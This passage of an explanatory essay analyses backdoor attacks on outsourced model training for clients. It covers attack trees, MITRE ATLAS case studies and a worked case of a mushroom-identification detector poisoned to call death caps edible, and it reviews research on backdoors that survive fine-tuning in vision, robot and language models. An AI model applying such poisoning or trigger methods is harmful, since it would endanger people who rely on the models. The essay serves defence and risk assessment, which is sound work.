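    - An annotator changes the labels
    - An outsider with a stolen password replaces the stored model
    - The firm builds on a public model that already contains the backdoor
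  - A yellow square is on the sign (OR)
    - The attacker puts it there
    - An accomplice does
    - A passer-by happens to leave a note there

There are four ways to get the backdoor in and three ways to get the square onto a sign, so a timeline describes one of twelve combinations.

The tree doesn't show whether the square appears a week or two years after delivery, or how an accomplice learned what the trigger was. Engineers who study machine failures put probabilities on similar diagrams, but this works poorly for attacks. Attackers choose and adapt, so the events are not independent and reliable figures rarely exist. Analysts usually compare what each path requires with the attacker's money, skill and access instead. Trees also change when defences change. If the client asks for a log of label changes, the annotator's branch gains a step for tampering with the log.

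### MITRE ATLAS and its case studies

MITRE also runs the main public catalogue of attacks on AI, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It started in 2020 under another name, with Microsoft as a partner. It sorts what attackers do into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the aim of a step, such as getting initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as logging in with a valid account. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary from the training company CyberDefenders, lists 16 tactics in the catalogue's May 2026 release.

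An ATLAS case study is an ordered list of steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a short description. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces one such case study. The attackers researched the target model, logged in to the network with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, copied both out, and used them to craft inputs that would mislead the model. The individual steps have no dates.

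CyberDefenders describe the case studies as real attacks on real systems, which is fair only if authorised tests and research count as attacks. Microsoft's own staff carried out the Azure attack, and Berkeley researchers carried out another in the catalogue, against online translation services. The collection is therefore good evidence of what is possible, but weaker evidence of what criminals do. MITRE later added a filter to the website that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which should help readers tell the difference.

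Readers can also easily mistake the order of the tactics for a timetable. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) points out that attackers can skip ahead, go back and repeat steps.

#### What the case studies have in common

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) looks for patterns across these cases. The researchers took all 15 case studies then in ATLAS, 60 reports from a public database of AI incidents and 14 research papers, and recorded which tactic came at which stage. They count these as 89 attack scenarios, but only eight of the incident reports contained distinct attacks with identifiable tactics, so the table behind the findings has 37 rows.

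The study concludes that attacks most often begin with reconnaissance or with "ML attack staging", which is preparation such as making misleading inputs or poisoned data. Its table supports this, but the two starting points come from different kinds of source. Ten of the 15 ATLAS cases begin with reconnaissance and none with staging, while 13 of the 14 research papers begin with staging. A paper about misleading inputs has no reason to describe how an attacker would first research a company, so its "entry point" mainly reflects where its description starts.

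The common sequences are also based on little evidence. Only two cases follow the longest, which runs from reconnaissance through gathering resources, reaching the model and staging to impact. A shorter sequence of staging, evading detection and impact is more frequent, but every example comes from a research paper.

The case closest to a tampered delivery is a backdoor attack on models inside mobile apps, which the researchers split into nine stages. "Persistence", which means securing a lasting foothold, is the fourth stage, and initial access is the sixth. In an ordinary break-in, an intruder has to get in before securing a foothold, but a backdoor's foothold is in the model, and the attacker can put it there before the victim installs anything.

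*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 93 threats, 26 of them from ATLAS. The four incidents it added to the table of stages all follow a different order, in which attackers reach the model before they get initial access. These analyses give a client no standard sequence to watch for, and none of the 15 original ATLAS cases involves a contractor hired to train a model for a client.

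### Two calendars on one page

The kill chain and the ATLAS case study describe the attacker's steps. A client has its own schedule, with dates for signing the contract, sending the images, reviewing progress, taking delivery, running the acceptance test and launching the product. In a network break-in, the attacker's steps hardly depend on these dates, since a malicious email can arrive on any working day.

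In outsourced training, the attacker's steps and the project schedule are closely linked. Ruth, the attacker, can't poison images that the client hasn't sent, and changing them after the last training run doesn't affect the delivered model. The client's chances to protect itself also depend on timing. Asking for access to the label log is fairly easy before signing but may be impossible a month later. If the firm deletes its training files 30 days after delivery and the first strange result appears on day 40, nobody can check whether someone altered them. An analyst would miss this by looking only at the attacker's steps or only at the project plan.

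An attack timeline also needs dates for the attacker's access. Foundjem and colleagues describe a fictional former contractor who lost his privileged account on a particular day but still knows roughly how the client's model works and can query it like any other user. They also define four attacker personas by access alone, from a member of the public who can only query the model to an insider who can reach all the code and data. Ruth has an insider's access even though she works for another company.

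A simple template puts both calendars together, with one row for each step. The row below is a generic example.

| Date | Actor | Action | Access needed | Trace left | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 9: after the client sends its images, before the last training run | Annotator at the training firm | Changes the labels on a batch of images | Permission to edit label files | Altered files, and a log entry if the firm keeps a log | The annotator's reviewer, or the client if the contract allows it to inspect the log |

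Entering the client's dates first is easiest because they are known. The analyst can then work backwards from the harm. For the detector to misread a sign on the road, someone must have launched the backdoored version. Before that, someone must have accepted it, and before that, it must have passed the test. At each step, the analyst checks whether the actor had the necessary access on that date. If not, the analyst removes the step or adds a row explaining how the actor got that access.

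Ordinary project steps need rows too, including the day the client reveals its accuracy target.

The last column is the most useful, but it is also the easiest to fill in badly because, in hindsight, almost anyone "could have seen" an altered file. The entry should name someone who had both permission and a reason to inspect the file at the time. If there is nobody to name, the analyst has found a gap, much like an empty cell in the kill-chain grid.

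### Why dormancy defeats the clock

Dates also allow a client to apply a rule known as time-based security, which the security writer Winn Schwartau put forward in the late 1990s. A protective measure is good enough if

P > D + R

where P is the time it holds an attacker up, D is the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender takes to respond. If a burglar needs 30 minutes to open a safe, the alarm goes off after 2 and the guards arrive 10 minutes later, the money is still there. With guards who take 40 minutes, the same safe fails.

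Detection can take far longer than most barriers would last. CyOTE (2025), a project at a US national laboratory, presented the Night Dragon break-ins at oil and gas companies as a 24-step attack on an invented firm. The real attacks probably began in 2007, and industry started to monitor them in November 2009, at least about two years later. The intruders also copied files and connected to outside servers, which gave defenders something to find.

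A backdoor gives defenders less time. Once a car is on the road and a yellow square is on the sign, the car misreads the sign in a fraction of a second. P is practically zero, and no response is fast enough to prevent the first error.

Before that, the backdoor may do nothing for months. This delay probably doesn't protect the client, because the trigger is rare in ordinary use and ordinary monitoring will probably find nothing however long it runs. D lasts until someone deliberately examines the model or the attacker uses the trigger on a day of their choosing.

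The client controls the interval between delivery and launch. Suppose this is 21 days, testing takes 10, and rejecting the model and keeping the old system takes 2 more. The client needs 12 days in total, so it can act before anyone is at risk. If it launches on day 5 and tests afterwards, it relies on the attacker to wait. This calculation assumes that the tests can find the backdoor, and a longer interval doesn't help if they can't.

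### A good story feels likelier than it is

Names, motives and dates make a scenario easier to check but also easier to believe. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this effect. In the most famous one, they described Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

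One objection is that the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That explanation works less well for another of the experiments, in which separate groups of professional forecasters each saw only one version. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

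An attack scenario works in the same way. "Ruth, whom the client refused to pay for months of extra work, hid a backdoor in the detector" sounds more plausible than "The delivered detector contains a backdoor", but it must be less probable. Tversky and Kahneman also found that, in a question about men's health, far fewer people made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage did. An analyst could similarly ask in how many of 100 such contracts each step would happen.

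Most people who find each step of a timeline fairly likely would probably overestimate the chance that all of them succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps correct this. The mushroom scenario by Dridi and colleagues has seven dated steps. If each has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.8^7, or about 21%.

The 21% is not an estimate of the real risk. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a developer who can poison images unnoticed is probably well placed to do the rest. If the first step has an 80% chance of success and each later one has a 95% chance once the previous step has succeeded, the overall chance is about 59%. The number of steps is also partly the writer's choice. The 2022 analysis records the Azure case in six stages, without the copying-out step in Prompt Risk DB's version. Telling the mushroom story in four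 steps, each with an 80% chance, would give 41%. All of these figures assume that someone attempts the attack.

#### What a single path leaves out

It is easy to overestimate the chance of one particular story and underestimate the chance of the harm, since the harm can come about in other ways. Suppose Ruth and an annotator each have an independent 21% chance of getting a backdoor into use. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 38%. If the client then adds a check that cuts one of Ruth's seven steps from 80% to 10%, her chance falls to under 3%. The check looks very effective on her timeline, but the overall chance falls only to about 23% because the annotator's route is still open.

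Blocking one step in a kill chain stops only a single attempt along a single route. A check that covers several branches of the attack tree, such as examining the finished model, is more useful than it appears on any one timeline.

Some branches are hard to think of. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) describe one that chains together weaknesses in different layers in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models. A malicious request triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the computer access the same rows of memory repeatedly. This flips bits in the neighbouring rows, where the model's parameters are stored, and the altered model then misclassifies objects. They present the attack as an illustration and did not carry it out, but it would change a model's parameters without any help from the trainer, and someone who starts with Ruth is unlikely to think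 of it.

#### Locating checks instead of forecasting

Defenders of the method can reply that a scenario only has to be possible, because it is meant to find places for checks, not to forecast attacks. This is right in many cases. If the timeline shows that only Ruth ever looks at the label log, that gap exists however rarely resentful developers sabotage a contract.

A client may have to choose between checks, because inspecting logs, paying for an independent examination and delaying the launch all cost money. If it can afford only one, it needs some idea of which attacks are likelier and how much harm they would do, and an attack timeline doesn't contain this information. A client that simply pays for the check suggested by the most vivid story, or turns down a supplier because the scenario made the risk feel real, is using the story as a forecast, whatever the author intended.

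The reply also fails if the scenario isn't possible. If Ruth's firm doesn't let lead developers edit label files, a check on her edits does not protect the client, so it is worth confirming the access column with the firm before spending money on the last column.

Finally, a check designed around one attack timeline may work only against that attack. For example, requiring someone other than Ruth to review her label does little to stop an outsider who replaces the finished model without touching the labels.

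## A worked case: the mushroom-identification app

Dridi and colleagues wrote a scenario about an app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs. A company hires an outside team to train the app's detector, and the team's lead developer puts a backdoor in it. Fifteen months after the project begins, the app reports a deadly mushroom as edible.

### Three people and seven dates

The case has three personas. The MushroomAI Manager acts for the client and wants an accurate detector. BadMushroom, the lead developer of the outside team, wants the detector to pass the manager's test but still label a deadly species as edible. The End User picks wild mushrooms and relies on the app to identify which are safe.

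The seven dated steps run from November 2023, when the project begins, to February 2025. In January 2024, the manager and BadMushroom discuss how accurate the detector has to be. BadMushroom's side collects and labels the photographs, trains an honest detector as a baseline, then trains a second version on a partly poisoned set. In June 2024, the manager receives the second version, measures its accuracy on validation images and accepts it. In February 2025, the End User finds a deadly mushroom that carries the trigger, and the app identifies it as an edible species.

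The name BadMushroom reveals the plot, but a real client can't count on such a clue. As with Ruth and the stop signs, the attacker's motive hardly affects the training steps, but it affects the last step much more. A developer with a grudge against the company wants a scandal, and any victim will do. Someone paid to harm a particular person needs a different and much harder plan, because they have to get a marked mushroom in front of that person.

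### Why a mushroom app

The deadly species is *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap. Its poisons, called amatoxins, stop liver cells from making proteins, and cooking doesn't destroy them. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues) attributes more than 90% of the world's deaths from mushroom poisoning to mushrooms with amatoxins. Even with treatment, 10–20% of patients die. The paper describes an outbreak in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, in which 39 people fell ill, three needed a liver transplant and four died. Many of the patients had previously gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries.

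*Automatic Fungi Recognition* lists three mushroom-identification apps that had each passed a million downloads by October 2021. One recognised 210 species and another 900. The detector in the demonstration recognises five species. That is enough to show that a backdoor works but far too few for a real foraging app, because the detector has no correct label for most of the mushrooms users would photograph.

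Dridi and colleagues used YOLOv7, an openly available object detector that developers can retrain. *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), a review of YOLOv7 by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that open models like this were not designed specifically for critical uses, but that organisations adopt them for such uses at scale because they are popular. It also warns that pickle files, a common format in machine learning, can run any code an attacker hides in them. BadMushroom could therefore attack the manager's own computers through the delivered file, with no backdoor in the detector, but the scenario covers only what the detector does.

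### What happened to the scores

Three of the five species are labelled edible and two poisonous. Dridi and colleagues first trained a clean detector. They then added the trigger, a small mark on the body of the mushroom, to some images of death caps and changed the labels on those images to *Russula delica*, an edible species. They included these images in the training data for a second detector. The mark blends in with the mushroom, and its position varies from image to image, which is why the paper's title includes the word "dynamic".

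Precision and recall were both 100% on images with the mark. The second detector found every marked death cap and labelled it *Russula delica*. The table gives the results on clean data, in per cent.

| Species | Score | Honest detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | mAP | 95.1 or 95.51 | 95.6 |
| All five | Precision | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| All five | Recall | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| Death cap | Average precision | 91.6 | 87.6 |
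| Death cap | Precision | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Death cap | Recall | 81.5 | 94.7 |
| *Russula delica* | Average precision | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| *Russula delica* | Precision | 77.7 | 64.2 |
| *Russula delica* | Recall | 100 | 100 |

The paper gives two mAP figures for the honest detector. The higher one, 95.51, is probably a slip, because the five species average 95.1. The backdoored detector scores half a point above the lower figure and a tenth of a point above the higher one, so it passes any overall mAP threshold that the honest detector passes. In the traffic-sign experiment, by contrast, a strict threshold could have rejected some of the backdoored versions.

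mAP rose even though the death cap's score fell by four points, because each of the other four species gained between one and three points. Overall precision fell by 4.7 points, with nearly all of the loss in the two species involved in the attack. Dridi and colleagues acknowledge "almost a 10% drop" for both species. That fits the death cap, which lost 9.9 points, but *Russula delica* lost 13.5.

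For an edible species, precision matters most to someone who plans to eat the mushroom. Both detectors found every real *Russula delica* in the test, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from precision alone. For every 100 real specimens, the clean detector drew about 29 false boxes with that label (100/0.777 is about 129). The backdoored detector drew about 56, nearly twice as many.

The danger of those false boxes depends on what was in them. A false *Russula delica* box on a patch of leaves is harmless, but one on an unmarked death cap could kill. The published figures don't break the false boxes down by species. The recall figure doesn't show how dangerous they are either, because a detector can draw two boxes with different labels around the same mushroom, and an app might display only one.

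On unmarked mushrooms, the backdoored detector's recall for death caps was 94.7%, compared with 81.5% for the honest detector. A careful manager who looked only at how many death caps each version missed would have picked the backdoored one. Some of the difference may come from the confidence threshold the researchers used, since a lower threshold raises recall and reduces precision. But average precision for death caps, which covers all thresholds, fell.

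These figures support a claim that the backdoor works on edited images and leaves the usual summary score intact. Dridi and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the method surpasses older ones that use a fixed pattern, but their results compare the backdoored detector only with one without a backdoor. They argue that a mark with no fixed position will be harder for defences to find. This is plausible, but they leave tests against three published detection methods (STRIP, Neural Cleanse and ABS) to future work.

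### The manager has nothing to compare it with

The fall in precision is easy to see in a table that compares the clean and compromised models, but the MushroomAI Manager has only the compromised model's figures. BadMushroom's side gathered and labelled the images, trained both models and kept the clean one. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues described, the client has its own training data and could hire someone else to train another model on it for comparison. The manager would first have to gather and label a new set of photographs.

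The manager has validation images, but Dridi and colleagues don't state where they came from. If BadMushroom's team supplied them along with the detector, the test is nearly useless as a check on the team. The developer could leave out the kinds of photograph on which the backdoored version draws too many boxes, and the drop in precision would shrink or disappear. If the manager got the images elsewhere, for example from a mycological society, the scores are a fair measure of performance on clean data, but they still don't test directly for the backdoor.

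The manager could have acted without a baseline, because a precision of 64.2% is poor on its own. More than a third of the boxes labelled *Russula delica* are wrong, in an app that people may use to decide which mushrooms to eat. If the contract had required a precision of at least 75% for every edible species, the detector without the backdoor would have passed, with 77.7% for its weakest edible species, and the backdoored one would have failed.

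That threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and whether a drop of this size can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of test images. BadMushroom would also learn the limits at the January meeting and could keep adjusting the poisoned set until the detector met them. Nobody has measured how much harder such limits would make the attack, but they would at least add some work for BadMushroom, whereas a target for overall mAP adds none.

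### Somebody has to mark the mushroom

Working backwards from the harm shows that the scenario includes nobody to mark the mushroom. For the app to make its mistake in February, someone must have put the right mark on a death cap that ends up in front of the End User's phone. The End User wouldn't have done so, the manager doesn't know that a mark exists, and BadMushroom's role is to train a detector.

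This missing person, whom the table below calls the Placer, needs almost none of what BadMushroom needs. The Placer never touches a computer or deals with the client, but must be able to recognise a death cap, know roughly where people forage, and know what the mark looks like. Only BadMushroom's side knows what the mark looks like, so the Placer must have learned it from them, directly or through somebody else.

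BadMushroom could act alone, leaving no messages for an investigator to find, but the developer would then have to appear in person where foragers go, possibly far from the office. With an accomplice, a second person knows about the crime and could reveal it. Either way, the attack leaves traces outside the training files that the three-person version omits.

The Placer also makes the attack look less practical. A marked mushroom has to stay in good enough condition until a forager finds it. The forager has to have this app and not one of its competitors, photograph the mushroom from a side where the mark is visible, and then believe the answer. Neither BadMushroom nor the Placer controls any of this. A trigger on a wild mushroom also reaches at most one picker, whereas one on a stop sign stays in place and is visible to every passing car. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success,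 the two extra steps, telling the Placer and placing the mark, lower the chance of overall success from about 21% to about 13%. Independence is also a more reasonable assumption for these two steps than for the others, because skill at poisoning a training set doesn't help with either of them.

Dridi and colleagues consider the physical version easy because a real mark only has to resemble the digital one and sit in the middle of the mushroom. They didn't try it, and it would take experiments with cameras to show whether a physical trigger works as well as an edited one. Dirt, slug damage or bits of leaf on wild mushrooms could also set off the backdoor by accident, because the trigger is meant to look natural. The 94.7% recall on clean images suggests that ordinary blemishes seldom do this, at least in that collection of photographs.

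### From June to February

Eight months pass between the delivery and the harm, and nobody examines the detector again. Brandecker and colleagues give October to April as the peak season for the two deadly *Amanita* species in California, with smaller numbers possible all year. A company launching there in June would have about four months before most of its users could come across a death cap, so an eight-week examination started at launch would finish in August, before the peak season.

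February is also a believable date for a mushroom poisoning in California, although in France the season peaks in autumn. A client can put its local mushroom season on its calendar and use it as a deadline. September is a sensible month to test the detector again, perhaps with photographs a mycologist took the previous winter.

A forager who gets a wrong answer doesn't act on it at once, as a car that misreads a stop sign does. The forager still has to carry the mushrooms home, clean them and cook them, which may leave an hour or more for another person to look at them. After the meal, delay makes the poisoning harder to detect. Stomach pain and vomiting often begin more than six hours later, when blood tests may not yet show liver damage. One of the men who died in California had gone to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the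 next day and died four days after that.

### Would anyone suspect the developer?

The scenario stops when the End User comes to harm. In a real case, the police, the company and the doctors would then try to explain what happened, and the obvious explanation would be that the app made a mistake.

Uncompromised apps often make this mistake. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), three researchers in Australia each tested three popular apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden. The best app identified 49% of the specimens correctly, and the other two identified 35% each. For death caps alone, the figures were 67%, 60% and 27%. The uncompromised detector in the demonstration did better, at 81.5%, but it had only five species to choose from.

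Newer tools don't seem to have solved the problem. A local newspaper article, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, describes a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten, and one tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The article adds that users see a single name, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

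People have already eaten poisonous mushrooms on the advice of software, with no known attacker involved. Sina's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口放心吃下剧毒蘑菇！* (2026) describes a family of three from Wuhan who picked mushrooms that looked like a prized edible kind and checked them with an AI tool as a precaution. The tool identified them as non-toxic, and the family cooked and ate them. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French poisons specialists saw a jump in cases and suspect that people had been using AI to identify species. Their suspicion is not a count of AI-related cases, but it shows that AI use was the explanation that came to mind first.

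One poisoning is weak evidence of sabotage, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a malicious trainer has sabotaged one mushroom app in 1,000, that an honest app calls one in ten death caps edible, and that a sabotaged app always does so when the mark is present. If 1,000 apps each assess one death cap, marked in the sabotaged app's case, about 100 honest apps and the one sabotaged app will call it edible. So when an investigator learns that an app has made this error, the chance that it was sabotaged rises tenfold, but only to about 1%. A higher error rate for honest apps would make the evidence even weaker.

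The physical evidence tends to disappear too. The End User has eaten the mushroom and may have washed the mark off first. Doctors can't always tell which species was responsible. *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia* reports that studies in places where a mycologist's opinion was hard to get identified the species in only 10–27% of cases. In South Sardinia, where a mycologist is quickly available, the figure was almost 99%.

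The best remaining evidence is probably the photograph. Californian officials and mycologists identified one of the deadly species from pictures that patients had taken. An investigator could edit the mark out of the End User's photograph and run the detector again. If the result changed from *Russula delica* to death cap, the investigator would have a strong reason to look at who trained the detector. But this works only if the app or the phone kept the picture and someone suspects the mark, which looks like a small blemish on the mushroom.

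The End User has reason not to rely on an app alone, even if its trainer is honest. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, considers these apps too inaccurate for safe use and warns that false reassurance can lead people to eat something dangerous or delay seeing a doctor. It cites the French food safety agency ANSES, which advises against eating any mushroom that only an app has identified. Following this advice also protects the End User from BadMushroom.

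### The scenario with the missing role added

The table repeats the scenario with the Placer included. Dridi and colleagues do not describe the events in rows marked "added", and the checks in the last column are suggestions.

| Date | Step | Actor | Access | Missed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The project begins, with an outside team to train the detector | MushroomAI Manager | Can still negotiate the terms | A right to see the images, labels and logs, and to keep copies |
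| January 2024 | They discuss the accuracy target | Manager and BadMushroom | BadMushroom learns what the detector must score | Separate minimum scores for each species |
| Before June 2024 | Collects and labels the photographs | BadMushroom's team | Every image and label | A mycologist working for the client looks through a sample |
| Before June 2024 | Trains the honest baseline | BadMushroom's team | The only honest detector | The client asks for it, or pays someone else to train one |
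| Before June 2024 | Poisons part of the set and trains the second version | BadMushroom | Training files and finished model | The client compares the files used in the last training run with an earlier copy |
| June 2024 | Tests the detector and accepts it | Manager | The detector and the validation images | Images from an independent source, scores by species, a search for backdoors |
| June 2024 to February 2025 (added) | Keeps the detector in use | Manager | The detector, and users' photographs if the app stores them | A second examination before the mushroom season |
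| By February 2025 (added) | Tells the Placer what the mark looks like | BadMushroom | Private contact with the Placer | None that the client could make |
| By February 2025 (added) | Puts the mark on a death cap | Placer | The place where it grows | None that the client could make |
| February 2025 | Photographs the mushroom and trusts the answer | End User | The app | An expert looks at the mushroom before anyone eats it |

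The client can't interfere with the two steps that involve the Placer, so adding the role doesn't give the manager a new check, but it does show more accurately who is dangerous. Vetting the training firm can't rule out an accomplice who has never worked there, and a developer who leaves the firm in July 2024 still knows the mark.

The mycologist's check looks like better value than the rest. Dridi and colleagues designed the mark so that a person looking through the images would be unlikely to notice it, but a poisoned image also has the wrong label. It shows a death cap labelled *Russula delica*, and somebody who knows mushrooms can see that error without noticing the mark. If 5% of the training images had such labels, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 45%, and it would take a sample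 of roughly 300 to get back to 95%.

One wrong label could be an honest mistake, so the mycologist would need to check more images before accusing anyone. The sample also has to come from the files used in the final training run, because BadMushroom has a clean set from training the baseline and could show a visitor that instead.

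## What each way of outsourcing lets a trainer change

BadMushroom's team could show a visiting mycologist a clean set of images because the contract gave the team control of every file. A company that hires outsiders only to label its photographs, or only to provide computers, gives them much less control.

The matrix compares five common arrangements. To fine-tune a model is to continue its training on new images, usually for a narrower task.

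| Arrangement | Images | Labels | Training code | Architecture | Weights before delivery | Test set | What the client can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer does everything | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer, unless the contract fixes it | Trainer | Client, if it gathers its own | The finished model |
| Client supplies the data | Client has the originals, trainer has a working copy | As for images | Trainer | Either | Trainer | Client | Its own originals and the finished model |
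| Labelling only | Client | Labelling firm | Client | Client | Client | Client, but it needs labels from somewhere else | Everything, including each label |
| Rented computing | Client, with copies on the provider's machines | As for images | Client writes it, provider's machines run it | Client | On the provider's machines | Client | Its data and code, and what the machines report |
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | Publisher at first, then client | Publisher at first, then client | Publisher at first, then client | Publisher | Publisher at first, then client | Client | The downloaded weights and its own part of the work |

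A client that supplies the data still can't see whether the trainer used it unchanged. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the client sends a cloud provider the data, the training procedure, the architecture and all the settings. The provider can still add any number of poisoned images, because it never has to show what it trained on.

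Rented computing carries the same risk if the provider is dishonest, since the logs come from the provider's own machines. But an employee there would have to interfere with one customer's job without disrupting it, which is probably much harder than what Ruth does as lead developer.

A client that contracts out only the labelling should avoid having the same firm label both the training and test sets. A firm that mislabels both in the same way could hide the kind of drop in precision seen in the *Russula delica* figures.

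### Where a backdoor can enter

Attackers usually poison images and labels, so any arrangement in which someone else prepares or holds the data is exposed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites researchers who inserted triggers by changing only the labels, so a labelling firm that can't edit the images is still a possible attacker.

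Whoever runs the training can also, in the most extreme case, leave every image and label intact and change only the order in which the model sees them. Jia and colleagues note that this can be enough to create a backdoor. Some of the stealthiest published attacks need control of both the data and the training process, so a trainer can carry them out but a labelling firm cannot.

Recent theoretical work suggests that this extra control matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) defines a class of backdoors in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising the trigger affects training only through the labels, not through the architecture, starting weights, settings or random numbers. It argues that these backdoors lack cryptographic protection, even if the attacker runs the training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by contrast,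 describes backdoors that let a malicious trainer produce adversarial examples at will, and far stronger ones than anyone else could. A client therefore has a reason to choose the starting weights and random numbers itself, provided it can check that the trainer used them.

Anyone who can write to the finished model file can edit its weights, including an outsider with a stolen password. The file may also change after the client accepts it, because developers often compress a model to run on a phone, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram describe attacks on object detectors in which this compression triggers the malicious behaviour. A client that tests only the full-size detector and ships the compressed one hasn't tested the model its users get.

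The architecture is a risk when the trainer or publisher chooses it. Gu and colleagues could assume that a client would notice an added trigger-detecting network because the client had specified the architecture. Someone who downloads a complete model has no specification to compare it with, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights but usually leaves the architecture unchanged.

Software libraries are a risk in all five arrangements, and also when a client trains a model entirely in-house. Researchers have shown that a tampered library can change the order of the data or the starting weights.

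### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

In the Swedish traffic-sign test, the client retrained only the later layers, and the backdoor partly survived. Fine-tuning every layer works much better against older attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% after full fine-tuning.

Their own attack is designed to survive full fine-tuning. The published model behaves normally even when the trigger is present, and the backdoor becomes active only after the client fine-tunes the model on clean images. A client that tests the model only before fine-tuning will therefore miss the backdoor.

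In one experiment, the attacker prepared the model with one collection of aerial photographs and the client fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then changed the model's answer to "parking lot" on 87.5% of the photographs that showed something else, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack.

The advantage was much smaller for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. There the trigger made the model label 71.8% of tumour slides "no tumour", against 63.3% for the best earlier attack, and the margins of error overlap. The standard attack success rate for the same slides is 91.9%, but it also counts tumour-free slides that the model should label "no tumour" anyway, which makes a large difference when there are only two classes.

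The attacker also has to guess what the client will use the model for and collect some similar images. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks. Having to guess makes it harder to attack strangers through a public model, but much less so if the client announces its plans or the trainer already knows them.

Results for robots are similar. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests a new backdoor in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the backdoor worked in 79.8% of real-world tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier one. In two simulators it reached 95.3% and 91.7%. Without the trigger, the backdoored models' performance was 95.0%, close to the 96.4% of ordinary models.

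Language models show the same divide between ordinary and purpose-built backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), ordinary backdoors had a persistence below 30%, and often zero, after fine-tuning on different tasks, while a purpose-built one kept 99–100%. Updating the whole model without any data from its original task lowered the purpose-built backdoor's success rate to 67%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on that task to 81%.

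In all three papers, the researchers compare their own new attack with older ones in settings they chose, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. Even so, the results show that a client can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning probably removes a careless attacker's backdoor, but the client can't tell from the downloaded model whether the attacker was careless.

### What outsiders can reach

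Published attacks often assume that the attacker can alter much of the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Their anonymous 43-question survey ran from April to July 2023, and they recruited through social media, professional chat groups and direct messages. Of the participants, 201 answered every question, and about three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

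Few participants gave outsiders access to the parts an attacker would need:

| What a third party can reach | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The remaining participants gave other answers or none. To plant and use a backdoor, an outsider needs access to both the training data and the inputs. Only 4.7% of participants allowed access to both.

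Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes attackers have more access than is realistic. Of 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier survey, 20 assumed that the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other 12 assumed less than 10%. As a rough measure of what an outsider could alter, the researchers asked participants how much of their training data came from public sources. Around 30% used no public data, and fewer than 11% got 10–30% of their data from public sources, the range that most of the papers studied.

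This conclusion doesn't apply to Ruth. The questionnaire distinguished access within the company, including its employees and clients, from access for third parties, meaning anyone. A hired training firm fits neither category well, and it has all the data. A stranger who contributes pictures to a public collection would struggle to poison a tenth of the training set, but Ruth could poison half of it. She is limited by what her colleagues might notice and what the acceptance test might reveal.

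A labelling firm that handles one batch in twenty can alter at most 5% of the labels, which is less than most of the papers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues assume. But the survey also cites attacks on image classifiers and object detectors that need less than 3%, so spreading the labelling over many firms isn't a reliable defence.

The most important finding for supply chains is that almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by third parties, while only 24.3% used no such models. As the researchers point out, an attacker who puts a backdoor in a model doesn't need access to the training data of those who build on it.

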